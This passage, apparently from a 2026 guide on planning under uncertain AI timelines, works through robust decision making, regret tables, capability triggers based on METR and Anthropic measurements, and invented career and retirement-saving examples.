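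Elmore's objection to finicky projects fails when the options have different lead times. Ines's job and doctorate are both sound plans, but which one she should choose depends on the date. As the commenter calebp told Elmore, even people running a campaign for a pause have to decide how fast to use its money and people. Greenblatt's exception also matters more than it did in 2025, because in April 2026 he nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated before 2029. Someone whose estimate has risen from 20% to 50%, as in his example, has good reason to review their plan.

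### When forecasting replaces deciding

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, calls forecasting a trap because it feels productive, and compares it to a game in which people enjoy being right when others are wrong. The forecaster estimates that effective altruist funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and sees few decisions that improved as a result.

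The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute's work had informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In one public example, Coefficient Giving launched a programme to fund better AI benchmarks, partly because of forecasts that existing ones would soon be too easy. The reply shows that forecasts sometimes change decisions, but is weak evidence that they do so often enough to justify the cost.

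Planners can check whether forecasts affect their decisions by listing what they did differently in the past year because of one. An empty list is fine if the plan was good for every plausible date, but then it is hard to justify spending hours a week on timelines. A clearer warning sign is that the planner can't name a probability that would change the choice. Without that threshold, no finding can settle the choice, and the planner will always have a reason to read another report.

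Another sign is that the planner keeps postponing the decision until after the next model release or forecast update. AI Futures Project planned to publish updates every quarter, so a planner who always waits for the next one can wait indefinitely. It helps to set a date for the decision before starting the research.

The problem can also show up in the planner's notes. They may contain 20 pages on when AGI will arrive and one line on what each option would achieve. Or they may record long arguments over differences too small to affect the decision. For example, a grant committee of six might spend four half-day meetings lowering its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 from 45% to 40%. If it would fund the same applicants at any estimate above 20%, the meetings take up 12 person-days and delay the grants without changing who receives them.

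## Making a plan that holds up if the forecast is wrong

A planner may not trust any of the available probabilities, and further study may not help. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study for RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes call this condition deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how actions lead to results, how likely the possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. AI timelines meet all three criteria, since forecasters dispute whether automated AI research would quickly lead to everything else, give dates decades apart, and disagree about whether early arrival would be good.

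### Testing a plan against many futures

Lempert and colleagues propose a method called robust decision making. Instead of looking for the best plan for one forecast, the planner looks for a plan that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe this as running the usual analysis backwards, because it starts from the plans and works back to the conditions in which they fail. It has four steps:

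1. List the plans, the goals and the things nobody can predict.
2. Work out how each plan would do in many different futures.
3. Find out what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
4. Compare the plans' strengths and weaknesses, amend them and test them again.

In 2007 RAND researchers used the method to help a water supplier in Southern California whose long-range plan had ignored climate change. They tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as a failure if costs were at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120. Most of these failures came from a combination of at least 10% less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water.

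The researchers then kept the plan's first steps but added a check every five years. If the gap between expected supply and demand had grown past a set limit, the supplier would take corrective action. That change alone cut failures from about 120 to about 30, and nobody had to agree on how likely a dry future was. Checking every five years would be far too slow for AI, but the same approach works with shorter intervals.

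Someone planning a career or a small budget can test the plan on paper against three or four possible arrival dates for advanced AI and a few other unknowns, such as who will be in government. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures at first, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), applies similar thinking to US national security. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however AGI develops. The strategy doesn't depend on AGI arriving by a particular date, but it does assume the United States could withstand a rival that develops AGI first, so that scenario is the most important one to test it against.

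### A payoff table

Leila, an invented example, runs a small charity that advises governments on AI. She can put all her staff on urgent advice (the sprint plan), train officials who will take many years to become influential (the slow-building plan), or combine the two (the mixed plan). The table shows how much good she thinks each plan would do if AI arrived early, in the middle period or late.

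| | Early (25%) | Middle (45%) | Late (30%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4.9 | 10 |
| Slow-building | 1 | 8 | 12 | 7.45 | 9 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 | 4 |

A plan's regret is how much less it achieves than the best plan for the date AI arrives. If AI arrives late, the mixed plan achieves 8 and the slow-building plan achieves 12, so the mixed plan's regret is 4, which is its largest for any arrival date. The slow-building plan's largest regret is 9, because it achieves only 1 if AI arrives early, when the sprint would have achieved 10.

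The slow-building plan has the highest expected value, but only by 0.15. If Leila moves five percentage points of probability from late to early arrival, the slow-building plan's expected value falls to 6.9 and the mixed plan's only to 7.25, so the mixed plan becomes the best on expected value too. A shift of 1.5 points would make the two plans equal, and no AI forecast is that precise.

Lempert and colleagues recommend asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. If the chances of middle and late arrival stay in a ratio of three to two, the slow-building plan is best when early arrival has less than a 27% chance, and the sprint is best above 58%. The mixed plan is best in between, so Leila doesn't need to know whether the chance of early arrival is 30% or 50%. At her own estimate of 25%, choosing the mixed plan over the slow-building one lowers her expected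 value by only 0.15 and cuts her largest regret from 9 to 4.

The mixed plan is only this good because its two halves help each other, as they would if officials who receive urgent advice later joined the training. If Leila split her staff evenly between the other two plans, and results were proportional to staff, she would get 5.5, 6 and 7, with an expected value of about 6.2. That is well below the expected value of the slow-building plan. Planners often assume that a compromise is robust without checking what it would achieve.

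Choosing the plan that minimizes the largest possible regret can also be a mistake, because this rule ignores probabilities. If early arrival had only a 2% chance, the slow-building plan would have an expected value of 9.4 and the mixed plan 7.4. The rule would still select the mixed plan, giving up two points of expected value to protect against something very unlikely.

The rule's result can even depend on a plan that nobody wants. Suppose a colleague suggests a fourth plan that achieves 18 if AI arrives late and nothing otherwise. The best result for late arrival is now 18, so the mixed plan's largest regret rises to 10, while the slow-building plan's stays at 9. The slow-building plan now ranks above the mixed one, although neither has changed. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely extremes and that members of a group can manipulate it. It is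 safer to use regret to find the situations in which a plan does badly, and then to ask how likely those situations are.

Not everyone aims for robustness. Lempert and colleagues note that an entrepreneur seeking great wealth may care mostly about the few futures in which huge gains are possible. A charity may reasonably prepare for only one possible arrival date for advanced AI if others are already preparing for the rest.

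### Saying how much is unknown

Leila's 25% could mean that she has strong evidence pointing to one chance in four, or that she has hardly any evidence at all. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published in May by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, suggests that experts distinguish these cases by reporting two more numbers alongside a probability. The first, belief, is the strength of the evidence for a claim. The second, plausibility, is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

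In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because you can rule out only two sides. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

In general, let C be the evidence for a claim, N the evidence against it and I the ignorance that remains, with the three adding up to 1. Then:

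belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Lohn writes about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the same numbers can be used for an arrival date. Suppose Leila puts the evidence for early arrival at 0.15, the evidence against it at 0.45 and her ignorance at 0.40. Her probability is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%, her belief is 15% and her plausibility is 55%. If she treats 15% and 55% as rough limits on the probability, she can rule out the sprint, which is the best plan only above 58%. Either of the other two plans could be best. With no ignorance and the same ratio of evidence, all three figures would be 25%, and the slow-building plan would be very slightly better than the mixed one.

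Lohn warns that belief and plausibility do not always work as limits on a probability, especially after someone has combined the views of experts who disagree. Combining views is the proposal's weakest point. If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, their combined belief can be anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on the formula and on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent evidence against a catastrophe or just ignorance. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming.

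The simplest part of the proposal is probably the most useful. Lohn suggests that policymakers who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A planner can ask any forecaster the same two questions. If the forecaster has little evidence either way, the planner should test plans against a wider range of probabilities.

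### How close two triggers are

A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that sets off a review or a change of plan. Sarma and colleagues give two examples that should make planners reconsider any plan that relies on advanced AI arriving late. These are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

The software trigger may be only months away. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to measurements METR published on 20 November, AI can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continues, AI will reach two-week tasks in about March 2027 and four-week tasks in late June.

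Those dates could be too early for real projects, which need more judgement than most test tasks do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had AI models design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. METR's standard measure is the length of task at which AI succeeds half the time, and few managers would hand over a three-week project with a 50% chance of failure. The dates could also be too late, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and companies may have better unreleased ones.

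Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was fairly regular, so the unevenness is mainly a reason to distrust trends that include very short tasks.

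Whether AI has met the research trigger depends on what "substantially automated" means. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to 胡 (2026), a Chinese news report titled *AI正自主制造下一代AI？*, Anthropic's AI, Claude, "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least "collaborated" on over 90%, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

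杨 explains in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* that "leads" in this index means people give high-level instructions and supervise while AI does most of the work. Anthropic was about halfway to the trigger in August if only leading counts as substantial automation, but had already passed it if collaborating also counts. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it in October 2026. Both projections rest on only two data points from one company. 胡 adds that Anthropic uses its own models to do the rating, and that AI companies have no common way to measure this kind of automation.

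A planner who adopts either trigger should write down the measure, the threshold and who will publish the figure. Otherwise it will be easy to argue later that the event has not quite happened. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to stay hard for years, and that none of these events alone changed policy dramatically.

### Commitments tied to what AI can do

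An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular step if AI shows a particular capability. Leading AI companies' safety policies contain such commitments, for example to strengthen their protections once a model shows a specific dangerous capability. People who disagree about when a capability will appear can still agree on a commitment because it requires no action until then, so someone who expects the capability in 2040 gives up little by signing.

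Leila could amend the slow-building plan by keeping some staff ready for urgent work and moving everyone to the sprint if a trigger shows that AI is coming early. Keeping those staff ready lowers her result by 0.5 if AI arrives in the middle period or late. If the switch works, she gets 6 if AI arrives early, 7.5 if it arrives in the middle period and 11.5 if it arrives late. The amended plan then has an expected value of 8.3, which is higher than the mixed plan's, and the same largest regret of 4.

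If she always notices the trigger too late, she still gets only 1 from early arrival, and the expected value falls to 7.1. The switch has to work in at least 18% of the early cases for the amended plan to beat the mixed plan, and in at least 30% to beat the original slow-building plan.

If a false alarm made her abandon the slow work for good, she would get only the sprint's 4 or 2. Even if the switch always worked in the early cases, a false-alarm rate above about 20% would make the amended plan worse than the original. This is a good reason for a trigger to start a review instead of an automatic switch. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn against treating indicators as trip wires, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. When a response has to be very fast, as when a company finds that a model is dangerous, it is better to agree on it in advance.

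### Noticing a trigger too late

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time to notice it and respond. Suppose Leila wants officials to be ready before AI can do two-month software projects, or about 320 hours of work. She expects to take three months to notice the trigger and decide, and preparing the officials takes another 12. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 18-fold in those 15 months. Her trigger should therefore be tasks of about 18 hours (320 ÷ 18), which AI passed around July if the trend held. If she waited until AI could do two-week projects (80 hours), she would have only about seven of the 15 months she needs.

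The most common mistake in setting a trigger is to choose the feared event itself instead of an earlier sign of it. A planner can check for this by imagining that the trigger occurs tomorrow and writing down when each part of the response would be finished.

Even specialists can be late to notice that AI has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on 15 July, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay probably did little harm. But at the current rate, the length of tasks that AI can do doubles in about 16 weeks.

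Outsiders such as charities and ministries can't check for themselves whether a company has crossed such a threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Outsiders should use several public signs and decide in advance what to do if the figures stop appearing. One option is to treat six months without a new figure as if the trigger had occurred.

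Measurement error can also make it unclear whether a trigger has been reached. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A planner with a trigger of 18 hours could not have known whether the model had reached it. If acting late is the bigger danger, the planner can require a review as soon as the upper end of the interval passes the trigger, and accept more false alarms.

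### Convenient futures and endless waiting

A planner who does all of this can still make the two errors that Ord describes in his essay for Forethought: choosing the credible date that suits their existing plans, and waiting for certainty. If Leila decides that early arrival is too far-fetched to include, the slow-building plan's largest regret drops from 9 to zero. The plan would then look robust in her table, but only because she had left out the future in which it fails.

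The US Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury made a similar mistake in 2007, when Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. They assumed that, without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues found that almost any other assumption about those payments led to the opposite conclusion. One way to avoid this mistake is to have someone who dislikes the plan choose some of the futures to test it against.

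A trigger such as "we will act once most experts agree that AGI is near" can look careful but amount to waiting for certainty. Two warning signs are that the trigger has no threshold or named source, and that the planner raises the threshold each time AI gets close to it.

### Reviewing the plan

A planner who writes down the forecast and the reasons for a choice can later see what has changed. Leila prefers the amended slow-building plan in principle, but the available triggers would probably come too late for her to switch, so she chooses the mixed plan. She estimates the loss from changing plans at 0.5 and includes it in her switch points.

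| Entry | Leila's record, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Early 25%, middle 45%, late 30% |
| Evidence | Belief in early arrival 15%, plausibility 55% |
| Reasons | AI's task lengths are growing fast, but it is still weak at tasks that need judgement |
| Choice | Mixed plan: almost the highest expected value, and less than half the regret of the alternatives |
| Switch points | Slow-building if early arrival falls below 21%, sprint if it rises above 65% |
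| Triggers | METR reports two-week tasks, or any leading company reports that AI leads half its research |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or within two weeks of a trigger |

With the switching cost included, she keeps the mixed plan if the forecast is between 21% and 65%, rather than between 27% and 58%, so she doesn't change plans every time a new forecast comes out. At each review she should update the payoffs as well as the forecast, since a new government or the loss of a key employee can change which plan is best without affecting the forecast.

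It is easier to see that a forecast is failing if it gives specific numbers than if it says only that AI will improve quickly. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR's estimate of the current length had already risen from about five hours to about 12, and she published a review ten months early, calling her forecasts much too conservative.

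A review should judge a decision by what the planner knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. If AI arrives late, Leila's mixed plan will achieve 8 when the slow-building plan would have achieved 12. That alone does not make her choice a mistake, because she gave late arrival a 30% chance and knowingly accepted that loss. Late arrival would count a little against her forecast, however. If a colleague had given it a 60% chance, the outcome would favour the colleague's forecast by two to one, which is weak evidence if they have no other forecasts to compare.

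She would have made a mistake if she had overlooked evidence that was easy to find, overestimated the mixed plan because she enjoyed the work, or ignored a trigger when it occurred. If she had left the possibility of AI arriving early out of her table, chosen the slow-building plan, and then achieved 12 because AI happened to arrive late, the review should still record a bad decision.

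## Choosing a career path

Ines and Tomas accepted the same forecast but made opposite choices because they had different alternatives. People also differ in how fast their influence is growing, if at all, and in whether they have savings to live on while they retrain, have children to support, or could return to their old job in a year. How well someone suits a path often matters more than timelines. The 80,000 Hours adviser who wrote about doctorates in 2023 thought people would learn more by asking how well they suited a particular programme than by asking how timelines affected the choice.

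### One forecast at two career stages

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, Benjamin Todd described three scenarios that he finds useful for career planning. In the fastest, staff at the leading AI companies are right that AI research will be automated within a couple of years, and AGI follows around 2030, or even in 2028 or 2029. In the middle one, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

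Todd suggests that most people aim for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario, though some people argue that everyone should act as if the fastest scenario were true, because effort would do the most good there. He points out that a student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029, and that someone who has spent ten years rising in government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He suggests that established people can concentrate on the fastest scenario, because their influence will grow less.

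A safer way to find the best period is to look for the one in which the product of a person's ability to help, the leverage of work on AI and the importance of decisions is highest. Todd instead places the best year where rising ability crosses falling leverage, but that point depends on the units used. The table applies the safer method to two invented people, using the weights from the master's degree calculation. Maya, aged 22, has just graduated. Her influence reaches twice today's level by 2029–2032, four times by 2033–2036 and five times later. The last figure is half of Todd's lower one because she may never be promoted. Stefan, aged 52, is deputy head of a technology ministry. His influence rises by 10% and then halves when he retires.

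| Period | Importance × leverage | Maya | Stefan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2029–2032 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2033–2036 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Later | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The columns show when each person should aim to be effective. They don't show which of them matters more, because both start from an influence of 1. Maya should build towards the mid-2030s, and Stefan should use the influence he has now. If the chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 is 50% instead of 25%, Maya's figure for that period rises to 0.81, which is higher than her figure for any later period. But her figures for the later periods still add up to about 1.7, so she shouldn't give up all her future growth to be slightly useful immediately.

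### Testing a model of the choice

In 2026 a first-year university student posted a simple model of Maya's problem on a forum. The student compared a sprint into technical AI safety research with a slower path of staying at university, building foundations and perhaps recruiting others. The sprint achieves 5 units if AI arrives early and 2 if it arrives in the medium term, by which time the sprinter has used up their money and energy without gaining deep knowledge. The slow path achieves nothing if AI arrives early and 50 units if it arrives in the medium term. At even odds the slow path averages 25 units and the sprint 3.5, and the slow path remains better until the chance of early arrival reaches about 91%.

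The student made up the numbers and invited readers to try their own. Nearly all of the result comes from the figure of 50, which is plausible for someone who becomes influential but much too high as an average for everyone who tries. The figure of 2 also looks too low. Todd recalls that people who moved into AI work around 2015 or 2016 are now often senior in the main nonprofits, safety teams and governments, so starting early was a way to gain influence.

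The next table changes these assumptions one at a time, and each change carries over to the rows below it. The replacement figures are also invented.

| Assumption | Sprint (early, medium) | Slow path (early, medium) | Sprint wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's figures | 5, 2 | 0, 50 | 91% |
| One in five on the slow path achieves 50, the rest 2 | 5, 2 | 0, 11.6 | 66% |
| The sprinter gains experience too | 5, 10 | 0, 11.6 | 24% |
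| The slow path does a little good early | 5, 10 | 1, 11.6 | 29% |

With all three changes, the sprint scores higher than the slow path at even odds, 7.5 to 6.3. The model also leaves out a plateau of several decades, which would favour the slow path again. The student was right that the size of the payoffs can matter more than the probabilities, so it is important to estimate the payoffs honestly. Anyone who calls a path an investment should be able to name the post or skill it leads to, and roughly what fraction of people who start on it get there.

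### A doctorate or direct work

Whether to do a doctorate depends on the best available alternative, how long the doctorate would take, what the student would achieve before finishing it, and whether their later career requires it. People who think about AI timelines tend to underestimate what the student would achieve along the way, because they assume a doctorate produces nothing for several years.

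The 80,000 Hours adviser thought a doctorate was usually more like an entry-level research job than more school, although the first year or two of an American doctorate may be mostly classes. The adviser cited Alex Turner's thesis on AI safety and a well-known paper that Collin Burns wrote as a second-year doctoral student. A campaigner for a pause in AI development, who had organised students at Harvard, added that doctoral students have some authority, flexible hours and a campus full of people to recruit.

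If Ines could do useful research or organising from the second year, and raised her rating of the doctorate under early arrival from 1 to 3, her switching point would rise from a 37.5% chance of early arrival to 50%. If she raised the rating to 4, the switching point would be 60%, so at even odds she should take the doctorate instead of the job. Her estimate of what she would do in years two to four can therefore reverse her choice even if the forecast stays the same.

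But she should base that estimate on ordinary students, not on Turner and Burns. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctoral programme in technical AI safety, argues that most academic papers have no effect outside academia. Doctoral students have little computing power and no access to the companies' unpublished models, and they often don't know which problems the companies find urgent. These limits matter less for theory, designing tests, and studying the inner workings of small models.

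Whether a doctorate is necessary depends on the career. Professors need one, and it can add credibility in AI governance, but *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* notes that the heads of the teams studying the inner workings of models at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. People who skip a doctorate that their career requires end up on a different path, which may be better or worse, rather than starting the same career six years earlier.

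Fortune reported a warning from Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, that doctoral students could be "throwing away" years of their lives because AI is moving so fast. The warning may suit Ines, who has a job offer, better than Tomas, whose alternative to a doctorate is studying alone in the evenings. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* accepts that a doctorate may be reasonable for people who have tried and failed to get a job in AI safety, and one reader replied that doing a doctorate is the easiest way for people without one to get research funding.

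Tomas could find out whether he has a better option. Todd advises people who want to move into AI work to take a short course, choose a type of role, and ask people in the field how to become the best candidate in three months' time. The next steps are to do a small project to show employers, apply widely, and review the results. Todd warns that many of these jobs attract a lot of applicants. Even so, Tomas would learn more about his choice from a few months of applying than from spending the same time reading forecasts.

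A doctorate takes three to seven years, but a student can leave sooner. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is by someone who decided before starting to review the choice later, and who did leave. Suppose Ines starts the doctorate thinking early and late arrival equally likely, and a year of news about AI is as informative as the 70% study described earlier. If the news points to early arrival, she leaves for a similar job, now worth 5 instead of 6 because she starts a year late. If it points to late arrival, she stays, and the doctorate is worth 6.6. The average is 5.8, compared with 5 for a doctorate she could never leave. Being able to leave closes most of the gap with the job, provided she would actually leave and could still find such a job.

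### AI policy now or seniority elsewhere

A writer on AI policy argued in the summer of 2026 that a few short periods may account for most of a person's influence, as March 2020 did for people working on pandemics. The writer saw the next one to four years as critical and advised people to be in a position to act when such a period comes. The writer had seen many people go from knowing very little to being a leading expert on a narrow question within 12 months, because some areas of AI policy are so new. Those cases show that people can become experts quickly, but not how likely they are to succeed, because people who tried and failed are harder to notice.

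Experience from other fields can also transfer. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy, worked on evidence-based policy at Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, and later led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank.

Whether to stay in a job for a chance at promotion or move to AI work now depends mainly on how long promotion takes, how likely it is, and how much the senior post could influence AI. Karim, a hypothetical finance official, could move to an AI think tank now and achieve 3 units of impact a year. If he stays, he will achieve 0.5 units a year on AI for six years, then have a 30% chance of a senior post where he would achieve 20 a year. If he doesn't get the post, he will achieve 1 a year from then on.

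If he stays, he loses 2.5 × 6 = 15 units over the six years. After that, staying is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 units a year on average, which is 3.7 more than the think tank, so he needs just over four years to make up the loss. He should stay only if he expects the important decisions to remain open for at least ten years. If his chance of promotion is 50%, eight years is enough. If it is below about 10%, he should move regardless of the forecast, because he would never make up the loss.

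Karim's colleagues can tell him more about his chance of promotion than any AI forecaster can. He can also decide in advance when to move, for example if he hasn't reached the next grade by the end of 2028. Without a date like that, he could keep using "gaining seniority" as a reason to stay in a comfortable job. The calculation also changes if he can work on AI in his current job. If his ministry asked him to oversee its spending on AI, and that work was worth 2 units a year, he would give up 6 units by staying instead of 15, and he would need fewer than eight years in total.

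### A skill for now or one that compounds

Fast AI progress leaves less time to benefit from a skill that is slow to learn, but it may also make a quickly learned skill obsolete. Suppose a short course in running safety tests makes someone 30% more effective straight away, while learning to manage people instead adds 10 percentage points steadily over each year of practice. After t years, the total gain is 30t percentage-point-years from the course and 5t² from management, so the two are equal after six years.

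If AI can run the tests itself after two years, the course's total stops at 60. Management then catches up after about three and a half years, because 5 × 3.5² ≈ 60. But if AI can also manage projects within three years, the course remains the better choice. The choice therefore depends on how long it will be until the important decisions, until AI can do the quick skill, and until AI can do the slow one.

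Todd expects a skill to gain value if it is hard to automate completely, makes AI more useful, produces something society wants much more of, or takes other people a long time to learn. Engineers who check AI-written code already report being busier. Todd also advises starting from what a skill is worth today. A student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber just because plumbing will take longer to automate, since the gap in pay may take many years to close.

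The change may come suddenly. In Todd's example, AI starts by doing 0.5% of a job, and its share grows eightfold each year, to 4% after one year and 32% after two. A year later, AI can do nearly all of the job. But someone who leaves when the share is 4% may miss the years in which the remaining human work is most valuable. A sensible time to start learning something new would be when AI does a fifth or a quarter of the work, which in this example leaves less than a year. People who need longer than that to retrain would need to start earlier, and they have more reason to keep some savings.

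### Savings, education and exhaustion

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, has not paid into his retirement account for about a decade. He puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50% (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Elon Musk makes the opposite forecast but gives similar advice. He thinks AI will create such abundance that savings "won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Neither forecast covers the possibility that someone reaches old age in a fairly normal world and needs the money.

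*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* offers a rule for that case. Someone who sees an X% chance of a normal world should save X% as much as they otherwise would, and preferably somewhat more. How much more depends on how much they would mind being poor. Suppose a worker would save 20% of income if a normal retirement were certain, and that savings would be useless in any other future. In a standard economic model, the share of income to save, s, then satisfies

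s ÷ (1 − s) = 0.25 × p^(1/γ)

where p is the chance of a normal retirement and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. At γ = 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 3, the worker is much keener to avoid poverty.

| Chance of a normal retirement | Simple rule | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 11% | 17% |
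| 20% | 4% | 5% | 13% |

Even a worker who thinks a normal retirement is only 20% likely should save something, and a cautious one should save over half as much as usual. *Motivations and incentives around AGI* (Mironov, 2026) describes another future, in which AI makes human labour worthless and only the owners of capital stay rich. If savings kept their value in that future, the worker should save more than the table shows. Mironov notes that people dispute this, because small savings might not help and property rights might not survive.

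A year without retirement saving is easy to make up for later, unlike a decade. Someone who planned to save $3,000 a year from age 30 to 65, at a 5% return after inflation, but saves nothing until 40 would then have to save about $5,700 a year to retire with the same amount. A commenter on *No one in my org puts money in their pension* adds that US retirement accounts also help before retirement, because means tests generally ignore them. People with risky careers also need money they can get to quickly. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* doubts that most readers have time to save enough to live on if their labour loses its value, but still recommends an emergency fund.

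Students who leave university can return more easily if it grants them a leave of absence than if they withdraw. One reply in *How do I plan my life* strongly discourages nearly everyone who wants an influential career from leaving college without an excellent alternative. The writer suspects that degrees may become more useful as signals, because AI will make it harder for employers to tell applicants apart with work tests.

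Exhaustion can cancel the benefit of a sprint even if the forecast is right. Someone who works 25% more but has a 40% chance each year of losing six months to illness loses 20% of their working time on average, so they get no more done than at a normal pace (1.25 × 0.8 = 1.0). If AI arrives late, they also have to keep this up for many more years. A slower path, such as a PhD, is not necessarily safer. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* describes doctoral students as unhappy on average, because they often work alone on hard problems for months without encouragement.

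A useful test for all three risks is to imagine the predicted date passing without the milestone and list what would be left: money, qualifications, health and people who would offer work. If the list is empty, the plan depends on a single date, even if the forecast behind it covers a wide range. *Rational retirement plans* includes a similar reply, which accepts that early dates may justify saving less, but probably not saving nothing.

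### What people actually do

Nobody seems to have measured how many people change their education, work or saving because of a timeline forecast. Most of the evidence is individual stories. Soares is one example. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* describes another, a student who left because she feared AGI would kill her before she could graduate. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) features the economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon, who were not saving for their children's college and were taking more expensive holidays. Their younger child will turn 18 around 2035, and on Ord's forecast transformative AI will more likely than not arrive after that.

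Reporters look for unusual people, so these stories can't show how common such choices are. Even to people who follow AI closely, such choices aren't obviously right. When Annapurna (2026) asked on the forum LessWrong in November, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, the first two replies were both against stopping. According to one, a person who saw an 80% chance of dying within two years would still need a plan for the other 20%.

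The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the closest thing to a direct test. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they gave people forecasts that put transformative AI as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. The experiment measured opinions after a single forecast, so it is weak evidence about someone who reads forecasts for years and then leaves university. Fossett (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered a randomised trial on how beliefs about AI progress affect decisions about learning. It was due to end in September, but the design is hidden in its public entry, which has no results.

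There is much more evidence about reactions to the job market. In an October 2025 survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 16% of US college students said they had already changed their field of study because of AI, although the respondents came from an opt-in panel. A student can change fields after seeing older friends fail to find work, without having any view on when AGI will arrive.

People who fear for their jobs don't always react as expected either. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) found that US workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings, although economists would normally expect them to save more. Some may already have been short of money. When Indeed Hiring Lab showed workers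 data suggesting that AI might replace more jobs, Japanese workers became more willing to use AI at work and American workers became less willing.

Many students expect gradual change. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) found in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* that 84% of respondents at Dartmouth College thought AI was changing jobs in their chosen field, not eliminating them. That may be one reason so few students seem to plan around a date for AGI, but the survey did not ask about AGI dates.

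## Choosing research projects

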